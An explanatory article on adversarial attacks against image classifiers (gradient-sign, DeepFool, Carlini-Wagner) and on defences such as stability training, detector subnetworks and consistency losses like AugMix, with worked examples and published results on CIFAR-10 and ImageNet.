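# Stability training and detector subnetworks as defences against adversarial perturbations

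## Adversarial perturbations and what a defence can promise

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model produce a wrong output. In the usual example, someone changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier labels it as a different object. Stability training defends against this by adding a term to the training objective that penalises different outputs for an image and a perturbed copy of it. Another defence is a detector subnetwork, a small second network that takes the activations of the classifier's intermediate layers as input and estimates whether the image is adversarial, so that the system can withhold its output or pass the image to a person.

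Early research on manipulated inputs dealt mostly with linear classifiers. Two works from 2013 extended it to neural networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to each correctly classified image that would make a network assign it to a different class. They found such a change for every sample they tried, on handwritten digits and on photographs. In their best-known illustration, AlexNet, an image-recognition network of the time, labels a column of unrelated altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065, on a scale where 1 is the distance from black to white.

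Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) approached the problem from computer security in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a 2013 work that went online four years later. They followed the gradient of a malware detector's score to alter malicious PDF files until the detector scored them as harmless. The method works on any classifier whose score has a gradient, including neural networks.

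### Outputs and distances

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. In a neural network the last layer produces one number per class, and these raw scores $z_i$ are the logits. The softmax function turns logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which users then read as probabilities:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, and ordinary training reduces it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, measures how far a distribution $q$ is from a distribution $p$, and is zero only when the two are identical.

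CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat the logits 4 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for each of the other eight classes. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 66% for cat, 24% for dog and about 1% for each of the rest, and the cross-entropy is 0.415. If a perturbation swaps the two largest logits, the network's answer becomes "dog", the cross-entropy rises to 1.415, and the divergence between the old output and the new one is 0.417. Unlike the cross-entropy, the divergence is computed without the correct label, so a low divergence is no evidence that either output was right.

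To say that a perturbation is small one needs a distance. The cat photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 (32 × 32 pixels, three colours), and the perturbation $\delta$ is a list of the same length. Its $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number. Its $L_2$ norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The two can disagree about which of two changes is bigger. Switching one colour value of one pixel from fully off to fully on gives 1 in both norms. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives only 0.031 in $L_\infty$ but 1.74 in $L_2$. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, and it means nothing until one has named the norm. (The scale matters too. Some authors count pixel values from 0 to 255, and there the same shift appears as 8.)

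The budget rests on the assumption that a person would still see a cat. This is hard to dispute for the smallest changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that an 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not respond to differences that small. For larger budgets, the norm only approximates human perception. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, make the same point about all the norms in common use, but still use them because other researchers do.

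### Four attacks

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues looked for the most confident error within a maximum distance of the original input, while Szegedy and colleagues looked for the shortest distance that produced a given error. Later attacks take one of these two approaches, and their results are read differently because a fixed maximum distance yields a success rate and a search for the shortest distance yields an average length. Attacks can also be untargeted, where any wrong class will do, or targeted, where the attacker wants a particular one.

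The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. Backpropagation, the procedure that tells a training algorithm how the loss depends on each weight, can tell an attacker equally well how the loss depends on each pixel. The attack uses only the sign of that dependence:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Here $J$ is the cross-entropy and $y$ the correct label. In a single step, the attack moves each of the 3,072 values up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute its success to the high dimension of the input. If a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, the attack changes the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. For a CIFAR-10 image and a shift of 1/255, that is twelve times the average weight, although no value has moved by more than one brightness level. According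 to *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017), Tanay and Griffin objected to this explanation because the unperturbed sum also grows with the number of inputs.

The method works, whatever the explanation. At ε = 0.1, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of the attacked CIFAR-10 test images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. These images had been rescaled, so 0.1 is not a tenth of the black-to-white range. But the gradient describes the loss only close to the starting image, so a single long step can overshoot. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates of around 63 to 69% for every budget from 2 to 32, so a sixteenfold increase in the budget raised the error rate by only a few percentage points.

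Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps in place of the large one. Their iterative version recomputes the gradient after each step of size α and clips the result, so that no pixel strays further than ε from the original:

$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x_n + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_n, y))\right)$$

Metzen and colleagues ran the basic iterative method with ten steps of one brightness level each. They also built an $L_2$ version that steps along the gradient, scaled to unit length, instead of its sign. If a step takes the image farther than ε from the original, this version projects it back onto the sphere of radius ε around the original.

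DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes a network's label, instead of fixing the perturbation's size in advance. If a linear function $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ separates two classes, the shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it, and the required change is $-f(x)\,w/\|w\|_2^2$. For a neural network, which is not linear, DeepFool takes a linear approximation at the current image, steps to the nearest class boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the real network's label changes. On one CIFAR-10 network, the perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's $L_2$ length, against 12% for the gradient-sign method. Szegedy and colleagues' search averaged 2.4%, but took over 50 seconds per image, compared with about one for DeepFool. DeepFool is untargeted and greedy. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say it is not guaranteed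 to find the smallest possible change, though they believed its results were good approximations of it.

That belief did not hold up well. Carlini and Wagner built an attack for the same purpose, finding the smallest change that succeeds, and put more care into the optimisation. In its $L_2$ form it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x+\delta)_i - Z(x+\delta)_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

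where $Z$ stands for the logits and $t$ for the class the attacker wants. With the cat photograph and the target "dog", the bracket starts at 4 − 3 = 1 and reaches 0 when dog draws level. The constant κ sets how far beyond that point the attacker wants to push. Biggio and colleagues had already given the reason for wanting a margin: a defender can catch inputs that barely cross the boundary by moving the threshold a little. The constant $c$ balances closeness against success, and a binary search finds the smallest value that still works. A change of variables keeps every pixel in its legal range. The use of logits instead of probabilities turned out to be important, because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1 and leave gradient descent with almost nothing to follow.

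Carlini and Wagner ran all four attacks on one CIFAR-10 network. The averages cover successful attempts only.

| Attack | Norm | Easiest target class | Random target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient sign | $L_\infty$ | 0.015 (99% succeed) | 0.029 (51%) |
| Iterative gradient sign | $L_\infty$ | 0.008 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) |
| Carlini-Wagner | $L_\infty$ | 0.009 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) |
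| DeepFool | $L_2$ | 0.85 (100%) | untargeted only |
| Carlini-Wagner | $L_2$ | 0.17 (100%) | 0.33 (100%) |

In $L_2$, their attack needed a fifth of the distance that DeepFool did. In $L_\infty$, the simple iterative method was about as good as theirs, and slightly better for the easiest target, which seems to conflict with the abstract's claim that the new attacks are "never worse". The results for the easiest target also make every attack look stronger than it is, because the network was only 80% accurate and an image it already gets wrong needs no change. Still, the gap between the one-step method and the rest is too wide for this to explain, so testing a defence against only the one-step method is an easy test.

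### What the attacker knows

A test's difficulty depends on both the attack algorithm and what the attacker knows. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaluated detection methods against three kinds of attacker, and their division has become a convenient way to classify attackers.

The zero-knowledge attacker targets the classifier alone, unaware that any defence exists. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of defence and how it was trained, but has neither the trained parameters nor the exact training data. The perfect-knowledge attacker has these too, and can search directly for an input that fools both the classifier and the detector. An adaptive attack is one designed against the particular defence in place, so the zero-knowledge attacker never mounts one. Carlini and Wagner credit this scheme to Biggio and colleagues, who describe only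 two attackers, one with perfect and one with limited knowledge of the classifier. The zero-knowledge attacker makes sense only when someone has added a defence to a classifier that could already be attacked without it.

Keeping a network's parameters secret gives it only limited protection. The limited-knowledge attacker can train a substitute on similar data, attack the substitute, and submit the result to the real system. This relies on transfer, which Szegedy and colleagues noticed early on. In their experiments, digits perturbed to fool one small network also fooled a second network of a different size, 6.6% of the time in one direction and 20.3% in the other. Those rates are modest, but the perturbations were as small as the search could make them. When Carlini and Wagner trained two undefended networks on separate halves of the data and allowed larger changes, images made to fool one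 network fooled the other 98% of the time.

Metzen and colleagues argue that perfect knowledge of a detector is a stronger assumption than perfect knowledge of a classifier, because a system must often show its classifications to users while a detector's output can stay internal. This is a fair description of ordinary deployments, but keeping the output internal gives little protection against an attacker who can train a substitute detector.

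The three tests also have a logical order. If a defence fails against the unaware attacker, it also fails against the other two, who could run the same attack. A defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand attackers who know less, provided that the full-knowledge attack was competent.

### Four promises

The designer of a defence can promise four different things. The earlier cat photograph and all the images within the perturbation budget around it can illustrate them.

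The most ambitious promise is a correct class: the classifier outputs "cat" for every image in the neighbourhood of a cat picture. The share of test images for which this holds is the robust accuracy. A weaker promise is an unchanged output, meaning that the classifier gives the same answer, or nearly the same probabilities, throughout the neighbourhood, even if that answer is wrong. Stability training adds a loss term to encourage this. A designer can also promise rejection, meaning that the system declines to classify a manipulated image and hands it to a fallback. Metzen and colleagues have in mind a semi-autonomous machine that switches off its autonomous operation and calls for a human. The fourth promise is a guarantee, a mathematical proof that one of these three properties holds for every image in the neighbourhood, including those that no attack has reached.

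None of these promises implies another, as two absurd systems show. A function that outputs "ship" for every input never changes its output on the cat, has zero divergence between any two outputs, and is provably stable for perturbation budgets of any size. But it misclassifies the cat, and its accuracy on a test set with ten equally common classes is 10%, which no attacker can lower. The second system is the original network with a detector that rejects everything. It catches every attack on the cat photograph but also rejects the untouched photograph. Its true positive rate, the share of adversarial inputs it flags, is 100%, and so is its false positive rate, the share of clean inputs it flags. On an equal mix of clean and adversarial images, the detector is right half the time, no better than chance.

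A useful measure has to exclude both the detector that rejects everything and the constant function. Robust accuracy with detection does so by counting an image only if the system classifies the clean version correctly and, for every perturbation within the budget, either classifies the perturbed version correctly or rejects it. The detector then scores zero, and the constant function stays at 10%. No accuracy figure measures the burden that rejected inputs place on the person or system that has to deal with them.

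Real systems fail in the same ways, but less extremely. A network can be perfectly stable under perturbation and still classify a particular cat as a dog. Another network's probability for "cat" may drop from 66% to 45% under a perturbation and still be the largest of the ten, so the class is right even though the output has changed considerably. If the classifier is right about the clean image and its class does not change anywhere within the budget, then it is right throughout the budget. This is hard to achieve because the function must be flat around each image and yet differ between images. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a shallow linear model cannot do both, while a deep network can in principle represent such a function. Training may not find that function, however, and the ordinary training objective does not require it.

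A guarantee rests on a different kind of evidence from the other promises. Carlini and Wagner describe two ways to evaluate a network's robustness. One can prove a lower bound, a distance within which no adversarial perturbation exists, or run attacks to find an upper bound. An attack that succeeds at distance 0.33 shows that the network is no more robust than that, but a failed attack may show only that the attack was poor.

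Carlini and Wagner's case study was defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. Its designers had reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that distillation had made the logits roughly a hundred times larger. This pushed the softmax outputs so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient usually rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, leaving several of the older attacks with no gradient to follow. When Carlini and Wagner rewrote the attack to use logits, they found an adversarial perturbation for every image they tried. Distillation did increase the average change an attacker needed on CIFAR-10, from 0.33 to 0.60 in $L_2$ for a random target class, but they judged this to be of marginal value.

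## Stability training

Stability training aims to keep a network's output unchanged when its input is slightly altered. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016) designed it, in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, mainly to help networks handle images from the web, many of which have been compressed, resized or cropped, rather than to defend against attackers. Such edits rarely change what a person sees, but they can change a network's output a lot. In one of their examples, a classifier gives "fox" a score of 27% on one video frame and 63% on a neighbouring frame that looks identical. With a 50% threshold, software would label only the second frame as a fox.

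### The method

Each training step starts with an ordinary image $x$, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. The training program makes a copy $x'$ and adds to every pixel its own random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. At σ = 0.04, a typical pixel moves by about ten of the 256 brightness levels. The network then processes both versions. The task loss $L_0$, for example the cross-entropy with the correct label, uses only the output for the clean image. A distance $D$ compares the two outputs, and training reduces the sum

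$$L(x, x') = L_0(x) + \alpha \, D(f(x), f(x'))$$

where $f$ is the network's output and α sets how much stability counts against the task. When the same image comes up again, it gets fresh noise.

A constant function would make $D$ zero, and $L_0$ prevents training from producing one only if α is not too large. Zheng and colleagues searched for good values of α between 0.001 and 1, and of σ between 0.01 and 0.4.

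The choice of $D$ depends on what the network produces. A classifier produces a list of probabilities, and comparing two such lists involves a subtlety discussed in the worked example below. For image search, the network produces an embedding, here a list of 64 numbers that places similar images close together, and $D$ is the Euclidean distance between the two embeddings.

The distortions that caused the trouble were compression, resizing and cropping, so Gaussian noise may seem an odd choice. Zheng and colleagues argue that a network trained against one kind of distortion does not become robust to the others, and that there are too many kinds to cover one by one. They hoped that unstructured noise would stand in for many of them. (It is a much weaker stand-in for an attacker, who looks for the direction in which the output changes most, while random noise almost never points that way.)

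Running the network twice per image makes training slower. To save time, Zheng and colleagues trained on the task loss alone, then added the stability term and fine-tuned only the final fully connected layers. They report that this worked as well as training the whole network with the stability term from the start. If so, the gain comes mostly from how the final layers weigh features that the earlier layers already computed.

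### Why the task loss never sees the noisy copy

An alternative is data augmentation, which trains the network on noisy copies of images with their correct labels. Zheng and colleagues tried this on a ranking task, in which the network is given a query image and must place a similar image closer to it than a less similar one. The score is the number of these triplets that the network orders correctly minus the number it gets wrong, counting only those in which one of the two candidates is among the 30 nearest results. Without noise, the network scored 7,312. Augmentation with noise of σ = 0.1 reduced the score to 6,300, and σ = 0.2 reduced it to 5,065, a loss of 31%.

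They call this underfitting, meaning that the network became worse at its task, not just that it failed to become more robust. A plausible reason is that strong noise hides the details that distinguish similar images, while the task loss still penalises the network for confusing them. The stability term is less strict. In its cross-entropy form, it is the ordinary classification loss on the noisy copy, with the network's own output for the clean image in place of the correct label. This allows the network to be as unsure about the noisy image as it is about the clean one.

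Zheng and colleagues tried only two strengths of noise on this one task. Recent work suggests that the amount of noise matters a great deal, and that training on labelled noisy images can help if the noise is limited and carefully scaled. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) reports that augmentation with σ = 0.1 did little harm on clean CIFAR-10 images, even when a large share of the training images was noisy, while σ = 0.5 degraded performance. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, gave a network one pass through noisy images for every five passes through clean ones, and scaled down the weight updates from the noisy images. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset to CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, the error on clean images fell from 25.7% to 24.9%. Without this scaling,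 the clean error rose to 27.6%.

### A worked example

Zheng and colleagues name the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the distance for classifiers. The formula they print, however, is the cross-entropy between the two outputs:

$$-\sum_j P(y_j \mid x) \log P(y_j \mid x')$$

If a network with three classes outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for the clean image and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for the noisy copy, the cross-entropy is 0.887 and the divergence is 0.085. The difference, 0.802, is the entropy of the clean output, $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$. It measures how evenly the clean probabilities are spread over the classes and does not depend on the noisy copy.

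The clean and noisy outputs come from the same weights, and Zheng and colleagues' description of the stability loss does not mention holding either output fixed. If training held the clean output fixed, the entropy would be constant and the two formulas would push the weights in the same direction. If neither output is fixed, the formulas still agree on the noisy copy, where both raise the logit of the first class and so move 0.5 towards 0.7. On the clean image, the divergence lowers that logit, which moves the clean output towards the noisy one, whereas the cross-entropy raises it, which moves the clean output further away, because a more confident output has a lower entropy.

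Unlike the divergence, the cross-entropy reaches zero only if both outputs put all their probability on the same class, and it can even be lower for the less stable of two pairs. Two identical outputs of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) have a cross-entropy of 0.802. A clean output of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and a noisy one of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) have a cross-entropy of 0.265, although they differ, with a divergence of 0.153. The printed formula therefore trains a network towards confidence as well as stability. The extra effect is probably slight at α = 0.01, one of the values used in the paper. It is unclear whether the paper's code followed the name or the formula.

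Suppose now that the correct class, which appears in neither formula, is the second of the three. The network is wrong about the clean image, giving the correct class only 20%, and the noise happens to help, since the noisy copy gets 30%. Data augmentation would build on this and push the 30% higher. The stability term is the same 0.085 as before, and it pulls the 30% back towards 20%. (The divergence also lifts the clean 20% a little, while the cross-entropy pushes it lower still.)

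During training, $L_0$ penalises the mistake on the clean image, and its value of 1.609 here far outweighs the stability loss. New images have no labels, so $L_0$ cannot correct a network that gives the same wrong answer for an image and its perturbed copy.

### Results on natural distortions

Zheng and colleagues tested stability training on three tasks, using Inception, a leading image-recognition network of the time, as the base network. For near-duplicate detection, they collected 650,000 images from Google Image Search and paired each with a distorted copy. As counterexamples, they used 900,000 pairs of different images, each pair taken from the results of a single search. The system counts a pair as near-duplicates when the distance between the two images' embeddings is below a threshold. With a higher threshold, it finds more true duplicates but also lets in more false ones.

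Stability training made true duplicates easier to separate from non-duplicates. The share of JPEG-compressed copies within a distance of 0.1 of their originals rose from 76% to 86%. At a threshold where 98% of the reported pairs were real duplicates, the system found 3.0% more of the compressed copies. For thumbnails, at a stricter threshold where 99.5% of the reported pairs were real, it found 1.0% more. There was little room for improvement because the network already did this task well without stability training.

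The table below shows the ranking and classification results. For ranking, the network had to order 14,000 hand-labelled triplets. For classification, Zheng and colleagues used all thousand ImageNet classes, and the scores are the percentage of images for which the network's top answer was correct.

| Task | Test images | Without stability training | With stability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking (score) | Original | 7,312 | 7,368 |
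| Ranking (score) | JPEG, quality 50 | 7,286 | 7,360 |
| Ranking (score) | Thumbnails of 30,000 pixels | 7,160 | 7,172 |
| Ranking (score) | Random crops | 7,298 | 7,322 |
| ImageNet (% correct) | Original | 77.8 | 77.9 |
| ImageNet (% correct) | JPEG, quality 50 | 75.1 | 75.7 |
| ImageNet (% correct) | JPEG, quality 10 | 61.1 | 67.9 |

The last row shows the results for compression at quality 10, which leaves visible blocks and smears. The untreated network lost 16.7 percentage points and the stabilised network lost 10.0, although it had trained on Gaussian noise rather than compressed copies. On the original images, the two networks performed equally well, within a statistical error of 0.3 points.

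The ranking gains are much smaller, between 0.2% and 1.0%. Zheng and colleagues write that the stabilised network scored higher on distorted images than the untreated network did on the originals. This holds for compression and cropping but not for thumbnails, where the stabilised network's score of 7,172 is well below the untreated network's 7,312 on the originals. The ranking results still support their case against augmentation, because no score fell.

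None of these experiments includes an adversarial attack. Zheng and colleagues knew the research on attacks well (Goodfellow is one of the four authors), and they present their work as an extension of it to unintentional distortions. Their results show that a network can become more stable under compression, resizing and cropping without losing ordinary accuracy, but they do not estimate its robust accuracy.

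### Stability training against data augmentation

Three years later, Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff compared the method with data augmentation in much more detail in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (2019). They trained ResNet18, a fairly small convolutional network, for 30 epochs (passes through the data) on undistorted images from 200 ImageNet classes, with 450 training images per class. They then continued for ten epochs with either stability training or data augmentation. They repeated this with different training distortions and settings, and tested the networks both on the distortion used in training and on others.

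They used the divergence proper, and for some distortions they changed it. A clean photograph is the natural reference for its noisy copy. With rotations, neither version has a better claim to be the reference, since a photograph turned by ten degrees is as good a photograph as the upright one. Laermann and colleagues therefore averaged the two directions:

$$D_{\mathrm{sym}}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)\right)$$

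For the outputs in the worked example, the reverse direction gives 0.092 and the average is 0.089, so the change hardly matters there. It matters more when a class has a probability near zero in one output but not in the other. With rotation as the training distortion, the symmetric loss gave higher accuracy than the original loss on rotated images at every angle, but lower accuracy on upright ones. With an unfavourable setting, the symmetric loss left the network less accurate on upright images than it had been before.

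The results for stability training and augmentation were closer than the paper's conclusions suggest. When training and testing both used Gaussian noise, augmentation did better at σ = 0.05, the strength the researchers considered realistic, and worse at other strengths. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, which puts stability training ahead in the practical range for every distortion. The methods differed more clearly when the settings were poor or the distortion was new. Badly chosen augmentation could severely reduce accuracy on clean images, and mixing in undistorted images limited the damage but also lowered peak performance. The results of stability training varied much less.

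Laermann and colleagues also trained networks on thumbnail resizing and tested them on JPEG compression. Even the best augmented network did nearly 10% worse than the untreated one, while stability training brought little improvement but did no harm. They classed resizing and compression as noise-like distortions. Within this group, stability training worked best when the network was trained with Gaussian noise, whatever the test distortion was, which is good evidence for Zheng and colleagues' choice of noise. Augmentation worked best when the training and test distortions matched, which helps only if one knows the test distortion in advance. Training on noise-like distortions brought no noticeable gain on rotations or crops. To cover both groups, they trained on noise and rotations together, and the symmetric loss gave the best accuracy on rotated images at all angles.

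They also tested adversarial examples by replacing the random copy with one made by the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, and compared three ways of training on it. Stability training penalised the difference between the outputs for the clean image and the attacked copy. Data augmentation gave the attacked copy its correct label. Adversarial training averaged the label losses on the two images, weighted equally. Against the same attack, the augmented network did no better than the untreated one. Stability training helped at every attack strength, and adversarial training did better still at medium strengths. Even stability training with Gaussian noise gave some protection.

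Laermann and colleagues warn that resistance to this attack says little about adversarial robustness in general, and there are other reasons for caution. They chose the networks to compare by their accuracy at an attack strength of 0.001, which they describe as just short of visible. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of one brightness level, so saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit format would round the attack away. (They also looked at adversarial training tuned for a strength of 0.1, where it gained against strong attacks and lost against weak ones, while stability training hardly changed.)

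The failure of augmentation is also puzzling. One setting applied the distortion to a random half of the images and kept the correct labels, which on average amounts to the same loss as the adversarial training. The two should have given similar results, and the gap between them suggests that details of the training had a large influence. No attacker in these tests took more than one step or tried to get around the defence. TRADES, also from 2019, kept the two-term form of the loss but searched for the most damaging copy over several steps during training.

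### AugMix and later consistency losses

The stability term became widely used under the name "consistency loss", mostly in work on natural distortions. The best-known example is *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019), which cites Zheng and colleagues among the sources of the idea. AugMix makes altered copies with short random chains of operations, such as rotation, shifting and posterising (reducing the number of brightness levels), rather than with Gaussian noise. It then blends the results of three chains and mixes that blend with the original, so that the copy stays recognisable however odd the chains were.

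Each training step uses the clean image and two such copies, and the task loss again sees only the clean one. With $M$ as the average of the three outputs, the consistency loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{orig}} \| M) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{1} \| M) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{2} \| M)\right)$$

This average treats the three outputs alike, so it is symmetric, like Laermann and colleagues' loss. The plain divergence grows without bound as one output approaches zero for a class to which the other gives a high probability. This average cannot exceed log 3, or about 1.1, so one badly garbled copy cannot dominate the training step. Results were worse with one altered copy instead of two.

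Hendrycks and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 corruptions (kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage) at five strengths. They kept these corruptions out of training. The following error rates are for a Wide ResNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| Random chains, no consistency loss | 17.0% | 43.6% |
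| Random chains with consistency loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Blended chains, no consistency loss | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Blended chains with consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

The altered images account for most of the improvement, and the consistency loss gives a further reduction of two to four points. Training with this loss uses three images per example, so some of its advantage may come from the extra data.

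Another test measures how often a network's predicted class changes between neighbouring frames of a short sequence in which, for example, the brightness rises slightly from frame to frame. The test uses no labels, so it directly measures whether the output stays the same. Averaged over four networks, AugMix reduced the rate of these changes from 4.3% to 1.6%. Adversarial training reduced it to 2.2%, but its error on clean CIFAR-10 images was 17.3%, compared with 5.1% for AugMix.

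New work still uses consistency losses, though what the network compares varies. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) penalises the divergence between the outputs for a clean image and a copy with mild noise or blur, much as stability training did in 2016. It adds a second penalty when the logit of the correct class does not exceed every other logit by a set margin. Because this penalty uses the label, it pushes the network towards the correct class, which the consistency loss does not do.

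*ByteAction* (2026) applies stability training to a model that reads the raw bytes of image files, and compares a lightly corrupted copy with a heavily corrupted one. The symmetric divergence is the natural choice because neither copy is clean, which is the same reason as with rotations.

*Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos, 2026) compares internal features instead of outputs. The method starts with two identical copies of a pretrained network. One stays frozen and processes clean images, while the other learns to produce the same features from distorted versions. Because the frozen network's features cannot change, the two networks cannot come to match by both drifting towards a constant output or overconfidence. After further training with labels, the second network correctly classified 84.6% of images with very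 strong noise (σ = 0.5), compared with 82.6% for a network trained only on labelled distorted images. However, the method needs a separate network for each type of distortion.

How much the consistency loss still contributes is less certain. In Wiemann and colleagues' experiments, AugMix with its consistency loss cut the error on CIFAR-100-C from 52.6% to 36.9%, while three other methods left it above 52%. Adding occasional passes through noisy images reduced it further, to 35.3%. However, the experiments did not include AugMix without the loss, so the altered images may again account for most of the improvement.

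Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) tested the loss separately in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*. NoisyMix, which then led the public RobustBench ranking for corrupted CIFAR images, includes AugMix's consistency loss. Siedel and colleagues surpassed NoisyMix without a consistency loss by training on computer-generated images, repainting some of the images in the styles of various paintings, and applying random simple edits. Adding the consistency loss to this recipe raised accuracy on corrupted images by 0.23 points on CIFAR-10, but lowered it by 0.76 on CIFAR-100 and by 2.94 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, even though the network processed three times as many images.

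## Random noise and worst-case perturbations

Stability training with Gaussian noise makes a network's output steadier when its input is noisy. This does not imply that the output will be steadier under attack, even though the noise is usually much larger than an adversarial perturbation. The implication fails even for a linear classifier with two classes.

### A flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions

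A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If we add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to each number, the noise has an $L_2$ length of about $\sigma\sqrt{n} = 0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$. If the boundary between two classes is a flat plane at an $L_2$ distance of 0.5 from the image, this length is eleven times the distance to the boundary.

Yet the noisy image almost never crosses, because only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary counts. If $w$ is the perpendicular direction, with length 1, that part is the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i \eta_i$ of the 3,072 noise values $\eta_i$. The sum is itself normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1, however many pixels there are. To cross, it has to exceed 0.5, which is five standard deviations:

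$$P(\text{crossing}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{0.5}{0.1}\right) = \Phi(-5) \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-7}$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. The chance of an error is about 3 in 10 million, so a tester would need around 3.5 million noisy copies to expect a single error.

An attacker who moves the image straight along $w$ needs a change of length only 0.5. If all the weights have the same size, each number shifts by $0.5/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.009$, or 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The noise typically moves each number by about 25 steps, but nearly all of those movements cancel in the sum.

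Higher resolution widens the gap. An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With the same σ and the same distance to the boundary, the noise now has length 39 and crosses with the same tiny probability, while the attacker needs to change each value by only a third of a brightness step.

### Networks that withstand noise and fail under attack

Trained networks behave in much the same way, although their boundaries are not flat. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) split three image collections into two-class tasks, such as aeroplanes against cats, and trained a small convolutional network on each task. For each correctly classified image, they computed the direction in which the loss rises fastest and looked for the shortest step in that direction, up to an $L_2$ length of 5, that changed the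 network's answer.

They then drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple of that step's length, and counted the image as susceptible to noise if any of them changed the answer. They ran the same test on two pretrained ImageNet networks. The noise columns below give the number of susceptible images as a percentage of those whose answer the attack could change. Except for ImageNet, the figures are medians over several tasks.

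| Test images | Changed by the attack | Changed by noise, 2 times as long | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1.4% |

Even the last column overstates how effective random noise is, because one success in 2,000 attempts is enough to count. In one example, the attack on a photograph of an aeroplane changed no pixel value by more than 0.05. Random noise with ten times the length of that attack made the photograph hard for a person to recognise, but the network still classified it correctly in 1,996 of 2,000 attempts.

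Sutton and colleagues also prove a bound for the flat case. If the boundary is at distance $\epsilon$ and the perturbation comes uniformly from a ball of radius $\delta$, the chance of crossing is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

which shrinks exponentially with the number of inputs $n$. For CIFAR-10 images and noise ten times as long as the attack, this works out at 1 in 10 million. With 2,000 attempts per image, noise should then succeed on at most one image in 5,000, but it succeeded on 41% of them.

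The most likely explanation is that the attack was weak. It tried one direction per image, so the length it found is an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error. If the boundary were flat and actually at 60% of that length, about one noisy copy in 2,000 would cross it. Differences of this size between attacks are common (DeepFool's perturbations were five times as long as Carlini and Wagner's on the same network). So the networks were probably even more fragile than the study suggests, with an even greater contrast between worst-case perturbations and random noise.

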